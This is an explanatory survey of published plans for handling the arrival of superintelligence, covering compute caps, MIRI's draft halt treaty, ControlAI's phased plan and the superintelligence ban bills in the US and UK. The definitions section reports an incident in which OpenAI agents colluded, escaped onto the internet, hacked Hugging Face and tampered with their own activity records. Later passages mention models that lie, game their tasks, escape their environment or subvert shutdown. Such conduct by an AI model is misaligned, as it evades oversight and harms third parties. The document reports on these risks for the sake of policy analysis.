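# Published plans for getting through the transition to superintelligence

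## What an end-to-end plan has to answer

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they intend to build it, and since 2024 researchers, campaigners, think tanks and the companies themselves have published plans for the transition. Some call for governments to ban superintelligence everywhere, others for the United States to build it before any rival does, and others for the United States and China to build it slowly while inspecting each other. An end-to-end plan is a published proposal that names who acts, what they do first, and the final state in which people can safely build superintelligence or have given it up.

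### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though some authors compare it with ordinary professionals and others with top experts. Superintelligence (ASI) is well above either level. The distinction matters because some authors would allow AI at about the level of the best human experts and forbid or postpone anything stronger.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it could get away with not doing so. Control means limiting what the system can reach and monitoring what it does, in case alignment has failed. In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of about 1,200 agents, AI systems that act on a computer by themselves, while they were running cybersecurity tests in supposed isolation from one another. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter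 and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, hacked the AI company Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all of the work, cases where AI does all of it, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In that broad sense, it has already begun. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, in which the AI-written share of the company's approved code rose from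 low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. That definition comes from Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 authors that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, which then produces better systems that add to it further. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's present chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

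But good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the simplest model, whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on the ratio r = λ/β, where λ measures how much additional research labour contributes and β how fast new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, the growth rate of AI software quality, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β), so each round of improvement comes faster than the one before if r is above 1, and progress fades if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from historical data, which makes each doubling of software quality take about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times faster than today after roughly 17 months.

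That figure is uncertain. In two of the three research fields behind it, the 90% interval for r extends below 1. The data also come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, which may have inflated r, and the calculation leaves out shortages of chips and data. Simple models of this kind can produce growth that reaches infinity at a fixed date, but Ord shows that this requires the time for one trip round the loop to shrink towards zero. A large training run can currently take three months or more. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers are divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible, with many rejecting the idea.

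Those who do expect one, or think it likely enough to worry about, want a plan in advance mainly because laws, institutions and physical safeguards can take years to set up. The equipment for monitoring a rival's data centres would take one to two years to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author did some of the writing for the plan it describes. An acceleration on the 17-month schedule above could be over by then. Ord adds that self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it, and that bigger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the failures of intermediate ones. Astral Codex Ten also makes a political argument, borrowed from the economist Milton Friedman, that real change happens in a crisis and that whoever has a plausible plan ready determines the direction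 of that change.

### Computing power

Many of the plans work by limiting or monitoring computing power ("compute"). Compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one arithmetic operation by a chip. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it fits a vast body of examples, and its training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so a single H100 would need more than 650 years for the same work. Developers instead spread the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and finish in months. Ordinary processors do this arithmetic and exchange results too slowly to replace AI chips.

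Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it rates this estimate as more precise than its GPT-4 estimate because Meta published more detail. The largest training run it knew of in September 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4 (2025), at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 24 times GPT-4. Even at peak speed, a run that size would take about 63,000 H100s three months. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest runs of late 2026 would exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, though Epoch AI knew of none that large.

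Many authors settle on chips because they are physical objects that few firms can make, whereas ideas and data are easy to copy and hard to trace. Astral Codex Ten names Nvidia and Huawei among the handful of designers, and TSMC, Intel and SMIC among the few manufacturers. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The largest sites are also hard to hide. According to Epoch AI (2026), the biggest known data centre had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s in November, and a site that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. Since more training compute has generally meant a more capable model, lawmakers can also set a threshold in FLOP before anyone has tested the system in question. The European Union's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks".

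A compute cap, a legal limit on the computation used to train or run a system, has known weaknesses. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software halves the compute needed for a given capability every 4.5 months. If that continued, a developer working under a fixed cap could, after one year, match what would have taken about six times as much compute at the start. The number of models above any fixed threshold also grows quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Finally, the usual figures count only the last training run and omit the experiments that lead up to it. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but probably used more to develop it when the experiments are included.

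### What counts as a plan

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, its forecast of a race between AI companies that ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group's *AI 2040*, which sets out its "Plan A", is primarily a recommendation. The group does not predict that governments will adopt the plan, but it does predict what would happen if they did. It wrote the plan as a year-by-year story to expose weak steps, a test it calls scenario scrutiny.

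Principles are easier to write than plans because they can leave open who would enforce them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes two principles. The first is to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people, though the limits may change over time. The second is to require proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each capability threshold. These principles alone are not a plan, but they come closer to one when read as the latest addition to OpenAI's older policy of iterative deployment, under which it releases successively stronger systems so that it and society learn from each.

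A company safety policy commits a single developer to certain tests and protections as its models grow more capable, but it does not bind that developer's competitors. OpenAI reports that in September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, at what it calls a real competitive cost, without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards.

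### Six questions

In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh sorts the available strategies into five types and asks what would have to be true for each to work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt, has a comparable set of four scenarios. Based on conditions like these, we can ask the same six questions of any plan: who acts, what triggers the action, how much time the authors expect to have, how hard they think alignment is, whose cooperation they need, and what must be true before anyone builds superintelligence.

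A plan has to name who will carry it out, which may be a company, a government, two rival governments or a new international body. In the strategy Parikh calls dominance, the United States or a leading American firm gains a large lead, uses it to make its systems safe, and then sets terms for everyone else. In coproduction, several states pool their money and researchers in a joint project, much as European states did with the physics laboratory CERN. Chan and colleagues write for policymakers, while OpenAI's proposal is meant for the other frontier developers to adopt.

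Some authors want to slow down now. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks the world should probably do so until it has the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters. Others would wait for a trigger, such as a serious accident or a measured level of capability, but both are hard to rely on. Parikh points out that a pause needs events to move slowly enough for society to react before a catastrophe, yet fast enough that people do not get used to each small step. OpenAI would base its thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet worked out how to recognise the start of an intelligence explosion.

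Estimates of the time available vary widely, even within one group of authors. The AI Futures Project expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. A plan that begins with a new treaty organisation would be much easier to carry out in 10 years than in 1. Parikh makes longer timelines a condition for both coproduction and what he calls standardization, an inspection regime like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

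These arguments depend heavily on views about alignment that often get little discussion. If keeping AI under control is easy, a modest lead gives the leader enough time to make its systems safe. If it is very hard, and safety research does not need help from stronger AI, a halt looks far better. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build as fast and as easily as they can, and thinks nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes for models that cheat and lie. OpenAI's position is that even perfectly aligned AI might escape human control, simply because it would be so far beyond human understanding.

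A plan that relies on cooperation has to address verification, or how one party can check that another is keeping an agreement without having to trust it. If one capable country ignores a halt, it may take the lead. Secret AI projects also become easier to run as computing gets cheaper. Authors who have given up on agreement look for strategies that one state can carry out alone, but these still depend on how its rivals respond.

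Finally, a plan has to say what condition, if any, would end its restrictions. Parikh requires any pause to leave a way out, through which people can build safe and powerful systems without destabilising relations between states and distribute the benefits widely. The exit condition may be technical, such as a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), or political, such as broad public consent. A plan may also have no exit, in which case the restriction lasts as long as governments can maintain it.

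### The plans

Several of the main plans date from 2024 and 2025. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and a large group of other scientists published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal Science. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *Situational Awareness*, and the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wrote *Keep the Future Human*, and MIRI argued for an "off switch", the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI published its proposal on 30 November in a post that News's *OpenAI proposes limits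 on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) attributes to its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman.

| Author | Date | Central move |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | May 2024 | Put far more research into safety and prepare rules that tighten as capabilities grow |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | A US national project to reach superintelligence first |
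| ControlAI | October 2024 | Prohibit superintelligence, then proceed in phases |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | March 2025 | Deter any bid for dominance by threat of sabotage |
| Aguirre | March 2025 | Cap compute and build controllable "tool AI" instead |
| MIRI | 2025 | Build an off switch and halt worldwide |
| AI Futures Project | July 2026 | A verified US–China deal that delays superintelligence to 2040 |
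| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | Monitor automated AI research, and prepare to constrain it and adapt |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | September 2026 | Slow capability gains so that safety work keeps up |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Shared limits on how far AI exceeds people, added to step-by-step release |

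## MIRI's proposal for a global halt and an off switch

MIRI wants governments to halt work on more capable general AI worldwide, and to build the ability to enforce a halt before they need it. It focused on technical alignment research until 2023, when it began to shift towards policy. Its Technical Governance Team has since published the two documents that make up most of the plan. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and argued for a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, then drafted a treaty to bring one about.

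### Why MIRI thinks alignment is not on track

A modern AI system's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, that training sets and engineers do not write by hand. Researchers can sometimes tie a pattern in the weights to a particular input or output, but nobody can say with confidence why a model made a given choice or what it would do in a situation unlike its training. Scher and colleagues conclude that nobody can directly give a model a chosen goal, even as models get better at pursuing goals over long tasks.

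Scher and colleagues argue that developers will not solve this in time because easier problems remain unsolved. Users still find "jailbreaks", inputs that make a model produce what its developer tried to prevent. Models also exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts. OpenAI's loss of control over its agents in July 2026, eight months after the draft appeared, fits the same pattern. Scher and colleagues expect the far harder problems to appear only once a system is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Today's failures show that training gives imperfect control, but they do not settle whether control gets worse as capability rises. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend the claim.

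Scher and colleagues' case for a halt requires only a much smaller probability of disaster. They cite a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10% is intolerable, because nuclear and other industries guard strictly against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. That comparison supports strong precautions, but whether a halt is the right one depends on how much risk the alternatives would leave.

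### Four scenarios

Barnett and Scher arrive at a halt largely by ruling out the alternatives. One alternative, Light-Touch, is roughly today's arrangement, in which private companies develop AI with little government interference. They doubt that it can last, because they do not expect governments to stay out once AI affects military power. While it lasts, companies race each other, foreign states steal their models, and developers openly release systems that could help terrorists make biological weapons. Barnett and Scher argue that weapons such as engineered pathogens are much easier to use than to defend against, in reply to people who hope that investment in defensive technology would keep pace with such threats.

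In a US National Project, the American government takes control of the country's AI development and races to superintelligence, then uses its advantage to stop everyone else's projects. Central control would make safeguards easier to apply and would limit the spread of dangerous models. But the project would have to keep its lead over China, avoid a war, align the resulting system and use it to achieve lasting security. The race would also leave little time to notice problems.

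Threat of Sabotage is a standoff in which the United States and China each threaten to disable any rival project that goes too far. It stays stable only while each side can monitor and sabotage the other's projects. The laboratories would therefore need security that stops terrorists but not foreign spies.

Barnett and Scher favour the Off Switch and Halt scenario. They rate all four scenarios on the risks they most want to avoid, including "lock-in", a lasting bad political order such as a stable global dictatorship.

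| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are the two researchers' own judgements and follow mainly from how they describe each scenario. They list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt separately from the risk ratings, so the low rating for war describes a halt that the great powers have already agreed on and are complying with. An attempted halt that broke down could look more like Threat of Sabotage, which they rate high for war.

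MIRI sees too little support for a halt at present, so its main request is for the off switch, which it thinks even people who reject its view of alignment should want. The ability to find and shut down an AI project would also help against terrorists or a system that had escaped its developer. The switch could first be used in such an emergency. A pause of months or years would follow, which the United States might start alone if its lead were large enough. A worldwide moratorium would then last as long as safety required, even if that meant centuries.

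### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues turn this into fifteen articles with notes on precedents, mostly from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council. At first, they would be its only members, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and keep the rules up to date. Its director-general could change the main thresholds in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

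The United States and China both have to join from the start. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a deal between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could take part through a side arrangement, the same way it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

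The central rules limit training compute. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the coalition. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code, data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, governments must ban training, though the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement, because many of them are already public and nobody can recall them.

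The ban would cover training runs much smaller than those behind today's most capable models. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-4 took about 21 times as much compute as the upper limit, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute. People could keep using existing models.

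### The largest unregistered cluster

Developers could evade limits on training by training in secret, so governments would also have to register and monitor chips. The rule would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. Chips would count as one cluster if they share a site or a fast connection. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in a declared facility and might have to use them remotely.

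Sixteen H100s is therefore the most that anyone could run unobserved. An H100 performs 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 16-bit number format that the draft uses as its standard. It is about twice as fast in an 8-bit format, but Scher and colleagues assume that a real training run achieves only half of the chip's peak speed, so the two adjustments cancel out. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is enough to reach 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years.

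Having to run a cluster for two years is a reasonable deterrent against secretly training a banned model from scratch. The deterrent against retraining an existing model is much weaker, because by the same arithmetic an unregistered cluster would pass the 10²³ FLOP ceiling on retraining in about 73 days.

Larger clusters are far quicker, and this sets the order in which Scher and colleagues would have governments find them.

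| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registration deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except at the very largest sites, each deadline falls at or just before the time when a cluster of that size could finish a banned run. The schedule is looser than the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s, but admit that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find.

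### Verification

At the declared sites, the technical body would monitor how owners use their chips. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the work an operator says it has done. They could also slow the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, its chips would have to stay off. Governments would track new chips from the factory onwards and would halt production wherever they could not do so.

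Permanent monitoring matters most at the big sites because a challenge inspection could come too late. A government that suspects a hidden project can request one, and the host country has 24 hours to let inspectors in. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could do eight times as much computation as the upper limit allows for a training run.

The harder problem is that the council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. As long as the United States and China are its only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, and would have all members offer asylum to whistleblowers. These sources might well expose a large secret project. But Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and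 a million H100 chips into China, so the monitors would begin with many chips unaccounted for.

### The ban on research

The most unusual part of the draft is its restriction on research, which is mainly meant to stop better methods from making the compute cap less effective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and a single invention can reduce it by more than that. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that counting chips would not help.

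Governments would restrict work on better ways of training general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips and ways of making them. The technical body would decide which of this work governments must ban and which could continue under supervision. A ban would cover funding, teaching and publishing as well as the research itself. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

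Enforcement would rely on the small number of people who can do this work. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The United States and China could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. One partial precedent is the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether this violates free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. Another partial precedent is an international centre that, from 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Scher and colleagues think this approach could help with AI researchers who lose their jobs.

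Both precedents come from a field where the dangerous work requires rare materials and large facilities. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach to AI unnoticed.

### Enforcement and withdrawal

Members would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stay outside the agreement, while those that join could keep their chips under supervision. If this did not work, sanctions and visa bans could follow. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could take what the draft calls protective actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Members that cheat could face the same actions. Governments that use force must explain publicly what they are attacking and why, and stop once the threat has gone. They may not use force to take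 territory or change a regime.

A country may leave the agreement on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it could still face protective actions after leaving. The terms are severe because North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### Objections and replies

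Critics can fairly call the research ban intrusive, and Scher and colleagues largely agree. They say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they are describing what a working halt requires. Their main reply is that going without the ban would be more intrusive, because improving methods would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those instead. This is persuasive if the ban can stay narrow. But Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and the line between a better medical model and a better general one will often be unclear.

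The enforcement clause could also start a war, though MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, presents it as part of a way to avoid one. The *Summary* argues that a state that understood the danger might attack a rival's project with or without a treaty, and that the agreement would give it other options, such as inspections and a dispute procedure. Under the draft, members form a defensive coalition. They treat an attempt to build superintelligence anywhere as a threat to all of them, rely on the right to self-defence in the United Nations Charter, and promise not to retaliate against one another for justified protective actions.

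That promise does not bind countries outside the coalition, and some of them have nuclear weapons. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite, including the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, were attacks on states without nuclear weapons. Inside the coalition, each member judges the evidence for itself before it acts, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. If the United States and China disagreed about what a Chinese data centre was doing, the clause could give legal cover for the kind of conflict that MIRI hopes to prevent.

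The halt also has no end date. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for the halt to last decades and can end it sooner if the problem proves easier. They accept that a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially, but say it might not be enough. Some critics expect AI systems to do the alignment research quickly. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones bring more of the danger the research is meant to remove.

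MIRI suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions but leaves the details open. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving alignment problems and would have to agree on which methods work. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. The United States and China would judge whether these conditions had been met, and each could veto any relaxation. The halt could therefore outlast the danger, or end early if either country lost patience and withdrew.

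A dictator could also use a system for tracking chips and researchers, and Barnett and Scher give their preferred scenario a middling rating on lock-in for a related reason. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. They would limit the danger by giving the monitors narrow powers and sharing control among several countries. Since only two governments would hold the decisive votes at first, the effect of sharing control would depend heavily on how soon the council admitted others.

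### Political will and the cost of delay

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet want this agreement, and that it would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. In its 2026 summary, MIRI replies that political will often appears suddenly, after a crisis or a surge of public concern. It expects any adoption of the draft to be gradual. The United States and China could start by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and by tracking their own chips. They could then warn each other of large training runs, test inspection methods together and negotiate limits, before other countries joined.

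Scher and colleagues claimed only that the draft would be sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025, so it may not be sufficient if they adopt it later. The draft lets people keep using existing models because Scher and colleagues assumed in August 2025 that those models could not do much to advance AI research. That assumption is weaker now that AI writes most of Anthropic's approved code, by the company's own count, although writing code is only part of research. If existing models can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control what people use them for as well as limit training. Scher and colleagues expect this to require more invasive monitoring, and they are not sure it would work.

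## ControlAI's A Narrow Path and the bills to ban superintelligence

MIRI's draft agreement depends on the United States and China joining at the start. The campaign group ControlAI would begin with laws that each country can pass by itself, then build an international system on them. Its staff set out this plan in *A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024. Almost two years later, lawmakers in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence, and ControlAI was involved in both.

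### The three phases

Phase 0, "Safety", consists of institutions, laws and policies that countries should adopt immediately. *A Narrow Path* claims that if governments carry out these measures correctly, they should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years.

National laws might not last if rival states suspected each other of cheating, so Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions that can withstand geopolitical rivalry and rogue developers. An International AI Safety Commission would oversee the rules, and member states would share a laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). Phase 1 has no fixed length. Its goal is an oversight system that does not collapse over time.

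Phase 2, "Flourishing", depends on governments first preventing rogue superintelligence and establishing a stable international system. Researchers can then work out how to measure intelligence and how to engineer AI that is safe by design. The goal is "transformative AI under human control". ControlAI's 20-year ban is short compared with MIRI's halt, which could last for centuries. But if the science takes longer than 20 years, the plan relies on the Phase 1 institutions to keep the ban in place.

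### Banning kinds of system as well as large training runs

A compute cap would leave gaps even if software stopped improving, because developers can make a finished model more capable by training it further or giving it new tools. ControlAI therefore wants governments to prohibit certain systems and practices regardless of size. The prohibitions would cover superintelligence, AI that improves other AI at machine speed, systems that can break out of the environment they run in, and "unbounded" systems, whose capabilities developers cannot show beforehand. Developers would also need licences for the largest training runs, so that a regulator could examine a project before it produced anything.

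Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, discusses the dangers of self-improving and unbounded AI in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. The ban on self-improvement would break the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. The ban on unbounded systems would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would be allowed to build a model only if they could predict its abilities.

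The self-improvement rule would be the hardest to apply today, because AI already writes most of Anthropic's approved code. A strict reading would outlaw how leading companies now work, while a loose reading would let AI keep improving AI as long as an employee approved each step, even if the employee understood little of it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 Aguirre's Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories named in Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, who was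 President Obama's national security adviser.

The second condition gives the public a veto even over a system that scientists consider safe. The signatories did not say how much agreement counts as a consensus or who would measure it. That made the Statement easy to sign, but it leaves the hardest decision to a later institution. The first condition is far from being met, given how divided AI researchers were in the survey that MIRI cites.

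### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. They narrowed the definition of what they wanted to ban before introducing the bill three weeks later. The table compares their summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* with their later announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, and with a British bill that Parliament received the same month.

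| Text | Banned for what it can do | Banned for the threat it poses |
|---|---|---|
| US summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily do so after modification | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| US bill as introduced, 23 September | Exceeds people across most domains | Can destroy or disempower humanity |
| UK bill, 8 September | No such test | Can seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading human authorities |

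The first American version would have banned AGI, because it covered systems that match people. The second covers only systems that exceed people, but its threshold is still lower than the usual idea of superintelligence, which is a system far better than the best experts in nearly all domains. A system slightly better than people in most domains could be covered. The threshold also depends on whether regulators would compare the system with an ordinary person or an expert, which is unclear from the sponsors' summaries.

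The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. Casar also stressed that it targets recursive self-improvement and prohibits using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

A separate, temporary pause would apply to any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in the European Union's AI Act. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not already released. GPT-4 had already passed that figure in 2023, so the pause would also cover models much less capable than today's best. MIRI's ceiling is ten times lower.

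The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, so its length would depend on appointments and rule-writing as much as on safety. A government could shorten the pause by issuing weak rules quickly, or prolong it by leaving posts unfilled. Afterwards, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

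The department would monitor advanced models throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. It could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Individuals who recklessly broke certain rules could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

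Sen. Bernie Sanders's office argues in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill holds companies to their own promises. It cites earlier statements in which Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would stop or pause if their systems outgrew their safeguards. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

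The Senate and House versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, both went to committee, and neither has become law. Sanders intends to revive the legislation when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Its prospects may be better then because Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, as Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. But President Trump could veto it, and he told the United Nations General Assembly in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." His Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard.

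### The British bill

ControlAI's influence is most direct in Britain, where it drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. The bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Regulators would monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could materially contribute to superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

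More than 70 members of both houses asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Bills from individual members rarely become law without government help. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further.

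### Measuring a capability before a model has it

A ban on dangerous capabilities works best if regulators can tell that a model will have them before anyone trains it. The introduction to *A Narrow Path* acknowledges that nobody can currently predict how intelligent an advanced AI will be. The order of the phases is therefore awkward, because the prohibitions in Phase 0 would benefit from a science of measuring intelligence that ControlAI leaves to Phase 2.

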